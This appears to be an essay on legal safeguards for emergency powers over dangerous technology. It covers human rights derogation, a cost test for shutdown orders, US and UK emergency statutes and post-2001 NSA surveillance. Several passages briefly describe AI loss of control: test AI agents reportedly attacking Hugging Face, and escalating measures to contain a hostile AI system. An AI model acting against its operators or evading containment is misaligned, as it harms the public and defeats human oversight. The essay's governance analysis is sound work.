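# Safeguards for Joint Emergency Powers over Dangerous Technology

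## What emergency powers are and what limits them

Emergency powers are legal powers, wider than a government's ordinary ones, that become available for a limited time when a defined danger arises. States keep them mainly for speed. Parliaments take months to pass a law, and regulators usually have to give notice, hear objections and wait out appeals, while an epidemic or a failing dam can do its damage in days. A government with only ordinary powers may have to choose between acting too late and breaking the law. Writing the powers in advance avoids that choice and lets a legislature decide, before a crisis, which facts officials must establish before they act (the trigger) and when their authority runs out. The risk is that officials who may skip the usual checks during a crisis will keep skipping them once it has passed, or turn the powers on people who had nothing to do with it.

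A technological emergency is a grave and urgent threat to the public from the failure, misuse or loss of control of a technology. Examples include malicious software spreading through hospitals and loss of control over an AI system, which means that the system acts against its operator's intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct it. In such an emergency, a government might want to use compulsory measures, which are orders that a person or company must obey under threat of penalty, such as an order to switch off a data centre or hand over records.

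### Companies, governments and international bodies

A company usually runs the dangerous system that a government wants to stop. The company also has the logs, the engineers and, for an AI model, the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone who has them to run a copy. Several companies may each know part of what is going wrong. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and shut out an intruder without knowing where the attack came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own AI agents, which were being tested at the time.

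Companies often lack the authority to stop an AI system. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, somebody usually had a practical means of stepping in on deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores but no clear legal authority to use it, while for vehicles and robots the means were mostly missing. Machine coding of incident reports is imprecise, but the pattern is plausible. It matters for emergency law because a power to order a stop is of little use if the system was built without a way to stop it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, accordingly have governments help secure model weights and developers work with them to improve safety practice.

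Governments can compel action, but mostly within their own borders. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that containing an AI system entrenched in several countries will require either coordination or a breach of other states' sovereignty. The paper's responses to a hostile system escalate from closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, to cutting networks and denying computing power, and finally to switching off power and production, when preventing something worse requires accepting catastrophic collateral damage. International bodies can address many governments at once, but they depend on those governments, and on companies, to carry anything out.

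Stopping a dangerous system can also cause harm. Perez notes that abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators were trying to prevent, and Gruetzemacher expects that a loss of digital infrastructure could break supply chains. Emergency law therefore also has to protect civilians who depend on the dangerous system.

### Ordinary limits on rights, and derogation

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), the main treaty governing human rights in emergencies, lets states limit many rights even in normal times, but it allows them to suspend rights only in severe emergencies.

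The articles on movement, expression and peaceful assembly each list their own grounds, such as national security, public order and public health, on which a law may restrict the right. An order that takes a public AI model offline restricts its users' freedom to seek and receive information, which Article 19 protects in any medium, but a state can defend the order on these grounds without declaring an emergency. Article 17, on privacy, is worded more loosely. It forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, and a demand for phone records or chat logs must meet that standard.

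How strict these rules are depends on what "necessary" means, and the fullest answer is in the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles*, a text that no state ever signed. Thirty-one experts in international law drew it up in Siracusa, Italy, in the spring of 1984. The Netherlands forwarded it to the UN in a *Note verbale* (1984), and it now circulates as the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). Under these principles, a restriction on rights is necessary only if it rests on a ground named in the Covenant, answers a pressing public need, has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. Proportionality means that a measure may do no more harm to rights than its benefit justifies. The state must also use the least restrictive means that achieves its purpose, and it bears the burden of justifying the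 restriction. In cases involving technology, the rule on means is probably the hardest to meet. If disabling one function of a model removes the danger, an order to switch off the whole model fails the test, however grave the danger was.

Derogation is a state's formal, temporary suspension of some human rights obligations in an emergency. Article 4 of the Covenant allows it only in a public emergency "which threatens the life of the nation" and which the state has officially proclaimed. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights grew out of a UN draft of Article 4 and uses much the same words. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the phrase refers to an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community, though a crisis in one region can be enough.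 The danger must be actual or imminent, and ordinary restrictions must be plainly inadequate to meet it.

*General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of Article 4, mentions a major industrial accident among the events over which a state might try to derogate. The Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, adds that ordinary restrictions on rights such as movement and assembly are generally sufficient in such situations. The European Court likewise first asks whether the ordinary articles justify a measure, and considers the derogation only if they do not. It seems to follow that, in a technological emergency, most shutdown orders and data demands would be judged as ordinary restrictions. Derogation would matter for drastic measures, such as confining a population or cutting a country's communications for weeks.

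It is harder to decide when a danger is close enough to justify emergency powers. The Siracusa Principles require an actual, clear, present or imminent danger and rule out measures based only on "an apprehension of potential danger". Read strictly, they could prevent a government from derogating over a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) that could help attackers but has not yet done so. The European Court is more permissive. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), on British measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it held that the imminence requirement does not oblige a state to wait for disaster, and it judges the threat mainly on the facts known when the state derogated. The European reading seems more workable for a fast-moving technology, but it also gives governments more room to exaggerate the threat, which makes the other checks more important.

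Even after a government proclaims an emergency, each measure must be "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation" in its length, area and content. Authorities differ on how closely outsiders should review a government's judgment. The Siracusa Principles say that a government's own judgment of what the crisis requires can never be conclusive. The European Court leaves governments a "wide margin of appreciation" because it considers them closer to events. The Human Rights Committee calls for measures that are exceptional and temporary, whereas the Court has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary and accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted for years.

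Deference to governments has had limits. In 1969 the former European Commission of Human Rights found that Greece's military government had faced no emergency that could justify its derogation. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Armenia in a case brought by a company, Dareskizb Ltd, because the government had not shown that post-election demonstrations threatened the life of the nation. The Court accepts that a state cannot supply every safeguard on the first day, but it applies the test more strictly as the danger fades. This is a sensible way to treat an order made in haste and then extended.

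Article 4 forbids derogating measures that discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. The list omits nationality, which matters when an order singles out foreigners, as the US order of June 2026 on two AI models did. Article 15 has no such list, but the European Court treats unjustified discrimination as disproportionate. In *A. and Others*, the Court ruled against the British measures because they discriminated unjustifiably against foreign nationals, as the human rights website EachOther explains.

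A derogating state must also notify the others. Under the Covenant, it must tell them immediately, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and again when the suspension ends. European states notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, for whom twelve days was prompt enough in one case and three months was too slow in another. The Human Rights Committee complained in 2001 that many notices were mere summaries, that some states had sent none, and that it had sometimes learned of an emergency only incidentally. The scheme is poorly suited to joint action because states derogate one at a time. Under European case law, a derogation does not cover measures outside the territory to which it applies, so a government that reaches into a neighbour's networks cannot rely on a derogation that covers only its own territory.

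Some rights are non-derogable, meaning that a state may not suspend them even in an emergency. The Covenant lists the right to life; freedom from torture, medical experiments without consent, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive criminal punishment; recognition as a person before the law; and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The European list is shorter, covering only the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war) and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment. The Committee adds that no emergency excuses hostage-taking, unacknowledged detention or an unfair criminal trial, and that states must always provide an effective remedy. In a technological emergency, a state could lawfully conscript an engineer, since the Covenant does not count service exacted in a calamity as forced labour, but it could not torture an engineer to get a password.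 A decision to switch off a power grid would put at stake the right to life of both the people the shutdown might save and the patients who depend on powered machines.

### What companies owe when they carry out an order

These treaties place duties on states, but a company usually cuts the connection or copies the records. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) partly address this gap by setting a standard of conduct for businesses, which the UN Human Rights Council has endorsed. The standard creates no new obligations in international law, but it applies whether or not the state meets its own duties. It says that a business should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms, investigate beforehand where its work might do so, and use any leverage it has over others to reduce the harm they cause.

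This standard is hardest to apply when a government gives a company an order. Under Principle 23, companies should obey the applicable law and, where it conflicts with internationally recognised rights, "seek ways to honour" those rights. This wording is vague, perhaps unavoidably. BIICL, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, lists a company's options: comply in some alternative way, challenge the order in court, delay, refuse outright ("responsible non-compliance"), or leave the country. Few of these suit an order that takes effect within hours. Realistically, a company can read the order narrowly, record its objections and sue, but the suit will come too late unless a judge can grant a stay, which suspends the order while the challenge proceeds.

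The Guiding Principles are stricter about gross abuses, telling companies to treat the risk of contributing to them as a question of legal compliance. They give the usual international standard for aiding a crime, which is knowingly providing practical help that has a substantial effect on its commission, and they make no exception for help that a government ordered. They also expect a company that has caused or contributed to harm to help repair it, but don't expect this of a company linked to the harm only through a business partner. It is debatable which description fits a firm acting under compulsion, but "contributed" seems the better reading because the firm performs the act itself. The state must still ensure that victims have a remedy, and it keeps its human rights obligations when it acts through an international institution.

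### A cost test for suspension orders

The human rights tests demand proportion without supplying a number. For one kind of measure, an order that suspends a system or service for a time, a rough sum can help:

p × L × e > C

An order is worth making only if p × e × L > C, where p is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, e is the share of the loss the order would prevent, L is the size of that loss, and C is the cost of the order to everyone it affects.

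This calculation comes from American accident law. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that Judge Learned Hand, in cases about tugboats and barges, reasoned that a shipping company should take a precaution when its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < PL. The emergency version needs the extra term e because a suspension seldom removes the whole danger, since other copies of the software may keep running elsewhere.

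As a hypothetical example, suppose a fault in a widely used system has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion loss. Suspending the system would prevent half of that loss but cost $40 million a day. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $10 billion × 0.5 = $100 million. A two-day suspension would pass the test because it costs $80 million, but a third day would bring the cost to $120 million and fail. If engineers learned on the second day that the chance of harm was 3%, the expected benefit would rise to $150 million. That would justify a third day but not a fourth, which would bring the total cost to $160 million.

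This calculation assumes that the benefit does not grow with the length of the order. If so, the calculation gives only a maximum length, and officials should prefer a one-day order to a two-day order because it would achieve as much for half the cost. The conclusion can change if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the repair takes three full days and lifting the order any earlier prevents nothing. Then, on the same figures, a two-day order brings no benefit, a three-day order costs more than it saves, and the government should not issue the order at all. An authority that wants more time should therefore explain what the extra days are for.

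The least certain number is usually p, because a new kind of failure has no record of past frequency. Halving it to 1% in the example cuts the limit to a single day. L causes a different problem when someone declares it infinite. *The Black Hole Case*, which concerns fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, illustrates this. One chance in a trillion of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss, which would justify any precaution, however burdensome. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for regulating AI without conclusive evidence of the threat, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which addresses worst cases to which nobody can assign a probability. That may be a fair argument for standing regulation, but as a basis for emergency orders it conflicts with the Siracusa rule against acting on mere apprehension, and an official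 who claims an unlimited loss is no longer weighing anything. If the official instead states p and a finite L in writing, a court can at least examine them.

Rights must limit which measures officials can consider, and must not be weighed in the sum themselves. If they were, a large enough L would always outweigh them. Torturing an engineer costs very little money, and no plausible price on the engineer's suffering would outweigh a $10 billion loss. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes a related view from the European Commission, which held in 2000 that the proportionality of precautionary measures "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". Adding up everyone's losses also hides who bears them. An order that cut off one ethnic group could score the same as one that spread equal losses across the whole population. So officials should first rule out measures that rights forbid,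 then find the mildest remaining measure that would still work, and only then ask whether its benefits justify the losses it would cause.

### Eight questions to ask of any emergency power

Perez considers four things when analysing any power to stop a machine: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. These work well for the decision itself, but the Siracusa Principles are more useful for what follows, from legislative review to compensation. Together, the two sources give eight questions.

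1. Who declares the emergency? The official who gains the power may be the same one who decides that the danger exists.
2. On what evidence? A trigger can require a finding of fact or only an official's belief, and the company under orders may hold most of the proof.
3. What may the authority order? A closed list of measures is easier to police than a general power to do whatever seems necessary.
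4. Whom may it order? The answer may be the developer of a system, the data centre that runs it, a bank, a telephone company or another government.
5. For how long? A sunset clause ends a power or an order on a fixed date unless someone renews it, and it matters who may renew and how often.
6. Who can challenge it? Judicial review, a court's examination of whether an official act was lawful, helps only people who have standing to sue and know that the order exists.
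7. What redress do people harmed by the order receive? They may include customers and bystanders as well as the company that obeyed.
8. What do reviewers examine afterwards? The Siracusa Principles call for a review of the continuing consequences of a derogation, as soon as possible after it ends. For a shutdown order the review should also establish whether the danger was real and whether the order reduced it, because p and e were estimates when officials signed.

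## The US and UK emergency statutes: time limits and control by legislatures

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a general emergency statute whose drafters wanted emergency powers to be temporary, but the two statutes set opposite defaults. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency continues for as long as the president renews it each year, unless Congress has enough votes to end it. This rule has allowed emergencies to last for decades. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse within days unless Parliament votes to keep them. That is far stricter on paper, but ministers avoided using the Act during Covid-19, so nobody knows how it would work in a long crisis.

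### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the Act partly to end emergencies that had been left in force. The journalist Becky Little recounts that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four of them, including the banking emergency that Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. Congress ended all four and set a procedure for new ones.

A president declares a national emergency by proclamation or executive order. The Act does not define an emergency, and Congress need not approve the declaration. The declaration makes available powers that Congress has granted in various other statutes, but confers none itself. The president must specify which of these powers the government will use.

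The president can easily extend an emergency despite the Act's sunset clause. Under the U.S. Code, an emergency ends on the anniversary of its declaration unless the president, during the preceding 90 days, publishes a notice of continuation and sends it to Congress. The president does not need new evidence or a vote in Congress to do this.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution that needed only simple majorities in both houses and no presidential signature, known as a legislative veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional because a measure with legal force must pass both houses and then go to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a president can continue an emergency with the support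 of just over a third of one chamber. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the southern border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

The statute also says that, every six months, each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency (U.S. Code). According to the Congressional Research Service's guide *National Emergencies Act*, both houses appear to treat this as permission to hold a vote if a member proposes one, not as a duty.

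With so little to stop them, national emergencies have accumulated. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list by a legal institute in New York, records 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Judging by its status notes, about 47 were clearly still in force. Ten of those dated from 2001 or earlier, and the oldest, over Iranian government property, dated from November 1979. Declarations have also become more frequent. The list has eleven from 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, to June 2026. An analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review found an average of about seven per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025.

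The age of these emergencies somewhat overstates the abuse, because all but a handful of the 91 rested on a sanctions law, and a sanctions programme can have good reasons to last. But the list also suggests that nobody takes the deadlines very seriously. An emergency over Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the president then renewed it anyway. An emergency over the security of the power grid, declared in 2020, seems never to have been renewed or formally ended. In August 2026 the president declared another on the same subject (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026).

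Officials can find it hard to let an emergency power lapse even when they doubt its value. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the terrorism sanctions that date from 2001. She thinks the sanctions have not meaningfully disrupted illicit finance, and that renewal continued "because letting the authority lapse was unthinkable". An official who lets an emergency expire gets blamed for the next attack, while renewing it requires only a one-page notice. Officials would face the same incentive in an AI emergency, where it may never be possible to prove that every copy of a dangerous system is gone.

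Congress can still end an emergency when the president does not resist. It ended the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, three years after the declaration.

### What a declaration unlocks: sanctions law and communications

The sanctions law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It applies once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The government may then, among other things, investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit transactions involving foreign interests.

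Presidents have declared emergencies over technology for years. The Brennan Center's list includes emergencies over malicious cyber activity (2015), foreign equipment and services in communications networks (2019), American investment in sensitive foreign technologies (2023) and bulk transfers of personal data (2024). In 2020 Trump used the 2019 emergency to restrict the video app TikTok, but federal judges blocked the restrictions because IEEPA exempts personal communications and "informational materials". A company might argue that these exemptions also cover an AI model's output.

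The foreign-source requirement would matter more in a loss of control. If an American company lost control of its own model in an American data centre, the threat would have no obvious foreign source, so IEEPA would be a poor basis for a shutdown order. The US order of June 2026 on two AI models rested on export control law instead.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over illicit drugs and the trade deficit and had imposed tariffs on most imports. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before. The government relied on the power to "regulate" importation. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains why six of the nine justices rejected that reading. Regulating does not ordinarily mean taxing, and the government could not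 name another statute in which it did. None of the eight other verbs in the clause refers to raising revenue. The power to "regulate" also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so reading the word to include tariffs would have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional.

Three of the six justices in the majority, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive action of extraordinary economic or political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, argued that tariffs are a normal way to regulate imports and that Congress would have understood "regulate" that way in 1977.

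The ruling limits emergency powers over technology less than it might seem to. The Court decided what the president may order, but did not decide whether a decades-old trade deficit was an emergency. It also described IEEPA's other verbs as covering action to sanction foreigners or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, so an order forbidding foreign dealings in an AI model would have a stronger legal basis than a tariff. The remedy was also slow. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but stayed their own decisions, so importers had to keep paying until the Supreme Court ruled, more than a year after Trump announced the first tariffs.

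Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president more direct control over networks. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a legal research centre, traces it to the Radio Act of 1912, under which radio licences let the president close or seize stations in war, peril or disaster. The conditions for using Section 706 now differ by medium. During a war, the president may order carriers to give priority to defence communications. The president need only proclaim a national emergency to suspend the rules for radio, close stations or hand them to a government agency. For wire networks, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the power over wire networks ends no later than six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress decides.

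JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticises the lack of a congressional vote before the president acts. Section 706 does require the government to pay just compensation for what it takes over, and an owner who rejects the sum can collect 75% of it and sue for more. Customers who lose their connection get nothing. It is also unclear how a law about stations and wires applies to the internet, which uses both, or to a data centre, which mainly computes. Using section 706 to isolate a runaway AI system would test this for the first time.

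### The Civil Contingencies Act

Unlike the American statute, the British one defines an emergency. The definition covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy supplies, communications or health services. There are now proposals for separate UK powers to shut down AI systems, but an AI system that was disabling hospitals would probably count as an emergency under the existing definition.

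The monarch makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them directly if waiting would cause serious delay. An emergency must be under way or about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and the need must be urgent. Ministers must conclude that existing law would be too slow or might not work well enough, and declare that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

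Within those conditions, regulations may do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do, including banning specified activities and confiscating or destroying property "with or without compensation". A minister could therefore order a data centre to close without compensating its owner.

Emergency regulations may never conscript people into the armed forces, ban strikes, change criminal procedure or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. They also may not amend the Human Rights Act or the emergency part of the 2004 Act. Without that last rule, a minister could use the regulations to abolish their time limits.

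UK ministers must put emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. The two Houses may also amend or cancel them. Even approved regulations expire 30 days after ministers make them. Ministers can then make new ones, but Parliament has to vote again. Courts can strike down regulations that breach human rights, even if those regulations alter an Act of Parliament.

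If Parliament is away, the Act requires its recall. *Civil Contingencies Act* (2020), a post on a British legal blog, points out that neither this Act nor the public health law that ministers used for Covid-19 deals with a Parliament that cannot meet at all. An emergency that disabled transport and communications could prevent Parliament from meeting, and the seven-day rule would then cancel the regulations while the country still needed them.

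### Why ministers did not use it for Covid-19

In March 2020 the British government instead imposed lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and rushed through Parliament a new Coronavirus Act, which became law on 25 March.

Ministers said that regulations under the 2004 Act would have been open to legal challenge. This worry has some basis, because the Act requires emergency regulations to be necessary. A court could have doubted that they were if the 1984 Act already allowed lockdowns and Parliament had time to pass a new law. A House of Commons committee was not convinced. According to Crisis Response Journal's *Covid 19 Reports*, it thought the 2004 Act could have served as a "stop-gap" while Parliament examined a permanent law properly.

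There was also a practical objection to using the 2004 Act. Professor King told a UK Parliament committee that renewing its powers every month would have been untenable. The Coronavirus Act also did things that suit an ordinary statute better, such as creating the legal basis for a scheme that paid the wages of 11 million jobs. The Bingham Centre, a rule-of-law institute whose independent commission reviewed the pandemic powers, likewise rejected the 2004 Act as a general tool for public health emergencies.

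*We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid* (Lent, 2020) suggested a different reason, that ministers wanted to avoid the Act's scrutiny. This is unproven, but they did face less scrutiny. Under the 1984 Act, approval of regulations can wait until an adjourned House returns. Ministers made the first English lockdown regulations on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May. The House of Lords Constitution Committee later complained that most of the new laws, including the most far-reaching, had come into force as secondary legislation, often without Parliament's prior approval.

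The government's case against using the 2004 Act seems strong for a two-year pandemic as a whole but weak for its first month. Strict safeguards in one statute do little good if ministers can achieve the same result under another. A legislature that writes limits into an AI emergency law would need to check what the telecoms, export and public health laws already allow.

The Lords committee also asked that Parliament be able to examine emergency bills drafted in advance. In its *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee's report on COVID-19*, the UK Government promised only to "always endeavour" to provide opportunities for that.

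### Limits on American governors

US states learned a similar lesson and changed their laws more. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reviews the changes in a commentary on AI emergencies. During the pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and other states also passed limits.

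Pennsylvania's voters also gave the legislature power to end an emergency by simple majority, without the governor's signature. Congress had lost the equivalent power through *Chadha*, and restoring it at state level took a constitutional amendment. The 21-day rule reverses the American default, under which an emergency can continue unless the legislature votes to end it. A governor who wants more time has to win a vote.

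Many state emergency laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made threat to life or property, so a governor could already invoke them over AI. Cato therefore proposes that a declaration should require verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, and should lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within about 14 days. Cato would also exclude the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property. It maintains that a governor could still respond in the first hours under these limits. That is doubtful if the independent findings have to come first, because the company may hold most of the evidence. A more workable rule would let a governor act on a stated belief for a day or two and require independent findings for anything longer.

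### What cross-country studies have found

Two statutes and a few state reforms are a small sample. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied the emergency provisions in national constitutions for years. Nine in ten countries now have such provisions. In *State of Emergency* (2024), they count at least 137 countries that declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019, and 99 that were under one at the same time in May 2020.

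Their main test concerns natural disasters, because governments do not cause earthquakes. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, scored constitutions from 0 to 1 on six features. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares, who must consent and on what grounds. The other three concern what the government gains, such as power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They then compared deaths across up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, using a regression that in simplified form is:

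ln(deaths) = α + β × ln(people affected) + γ × (powers gained) + controls

γ was about +0.81, though it should be negative if emergency powers save lives. A constitution that scores one standard deviation (0.18) higher for powers gained by the government goes with about 16% more deaths (e^(0.81 × 0.18) ≈ 1.16), for a disaster affecting the same number of people. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no significant difference to deaths overall.

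Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They controlled for income, region and type of government, and found no sign that disaster-prone countries write more permissive constitutions. But the link between broad powers and deaths was no stronger in years when a government had declared an emergency, which fits their explanation badly. Broad emergency powers may be a symptom of a badly run state rather than the cause of the deaths. The study is at least evidence against the common assumption that more power saves more lives.

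In a later study, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful, or about 13%. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers or kept it going beyond the constitutional limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. For Covid-19, however, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in their book *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely where the rule of law was better. They also report that governments used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency, much as British ministers used the 1984 Act, and that countries take longer to return to normal where the emergency gave the executive more power.

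### Three theories of emergency power

Legal scholars disagree about whether better rules could fix these problems. Bruce Ackerman argues in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that they could. His plan, designed for terrorist attacks, would let the executive act alone only briefly. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need majorities of 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so a small minority could eventually end any emergency.

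Such a rule would have ended the 2019 border emergency quickly, and the one that began in September 2001 would probably have ended many years ago. The rule would work less well against an emergency that was popular but abusive, and it could end a necessary one. If a dangerous AI system were still running after eight months, 21% of legislators could stop the response or demand concessions for continuing it. Bjørnskov and colleagues also found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. That is only a correlation, but together with Britain's choice in 2020 it suggests that governments facing a difficult vote may look for a way round it. Ackerman's thresholds would therefore need to cover the powers that governments could use instead.

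Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule take the opposite view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that the executive has the best information and can act fastest, so judges and legislators who second-guess it in an emergency will make matters worse on average. They also doubt that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. Abiri and Guidi's study of Covid-19 cases lends some support to their low opinion of judges. It found that courts reacted "incoherently and ineffectively", though Abiri and Guidi want better legal tools, not more deference.

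Most of the other evidence goes against Posner and Vermeule. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Leaders who already mean to weaken democracy may be more likely to declare emergencies, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the emergencies themselves. But deference would help those leaders most. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes the same link in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. In the United States, Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, complains that presidents have often tried to turn emergency powers into blank checks. The tariffs are an example, since a trade deficit that had lasted for decades required neither secrecy nor speed.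 The argument for deference is much stronger in the first hours of a fast-moving failure, when a judge has no more evidence than the official does.

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross proposes keeping extraordinary powers out of the law. He argues that an official who believes only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe should commit it openly and then ask the public to approve. If the public refuses, the official may face prosecution, lawsuits or dismissal. Gross wants to stop exceptional measures from becoming precedents for ordinary times.

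American practice gives his worry some support. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court found that IEEPA's text did not authorise President Jimmy Carter to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, but it upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had seemed to accept broad executive action in such matters. More than forty years later, the government cited that decision to defend the tariffs, and the Court replied that the decision was "exceedingly narrow".

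His remedy is harder to defend. Officials with statutes this broad have little reason to admit breaking the law, and the 115 unlawful emergencies suggest that many break it without asking forgiveness. The public that grants approval may also not include the people who were harmed, such as foreign customers of a service the government shut down. A company would be in a worse position than the official, because it would have to decide within hours whether to carry out an order that both sides knew to be illegal, without knowing whether a later pardon would cover its engineers.

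## Secret surveillance with telephone companies after September 2001

Declarations under the American and British emergency statutes are public, so legislators and judges can read them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush also took emergency measures in secret, on his own claimed constitutional authority. From October 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, collected calls, emails and phone records inside the United States. It did this with help from telephone and internet companies and without the court orders that a statute required. The President's Surveillance Program, as this was called, ran until early 2007. It had time limits, legal certificates and briefings for Congress, but these failed to catch serious legal errors for more than two years, mainly because the White House let so few people examine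 the program.

### How the programme worked

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretapped anyone in the United States for intelligence purposes. In an emergency, the attorney general could approve 72 hours of surveillance before going to the court, and the government needed no order for the first 15 days after a declaration of war.

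The NSA thought the FISA process was too slow. According to a leaked draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), an ordinary request took four to six weeks to produce data. Even an emergency request took a day or more, because several sets of lawyers had to be sure that the court would agree. Congress amended other parts of FISA that autumn, and the government could have asked it to relax these rules too. But the draft cites anecdotal evidence that officials feared a public debate would expose their methods.

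Instead, on 4 October 2001, Bush signed an authorisation that the vice president's lawyer, David Addington, had drafted. It covered the content of phone calls and internet messages and their metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. To collect content, the NSA needed grounds to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in terrorism. The rules for metadata were looser, and two companies eventually supplied records of every call on their long-distance and international networks.

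Telephone companies owned the cables and switches, so the NSA could do little without their help. Three companies gave it access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. Between October 2001 and December 2006, the agency sent 147 letters to five companies, with a new batch after each renewal of the programme. The letters said that the president had authorised the companies' help and, with one exception, that the attorney general had found it lawful.

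NSA staff also told the companies that taking part was voluntary. This removed a safeguard, because without an order the companies had nothing to ask a court to set aside. Their customers had the most reason to object but did not know the companies were taking part.

### Why the time limits and reviews did not work

The programme had a kind of sunset clause, because each authorisation expired after about 45 days. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies, explains how renewal worked. CIA analysts, who at first did not know the purpose, wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph saying that terrorists were able and willing to strike inside the United States and recommending that the surveillance continue. A senior White House official had originally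 supplied this paragraph. If the CIA's lawyers thought the case too weak, they asked the analysts for more threat information or a revised draft. No CIA director ever declined to sign the resulting memo. Staff at the centre that later took over preparing these documents called them the "scary memos".

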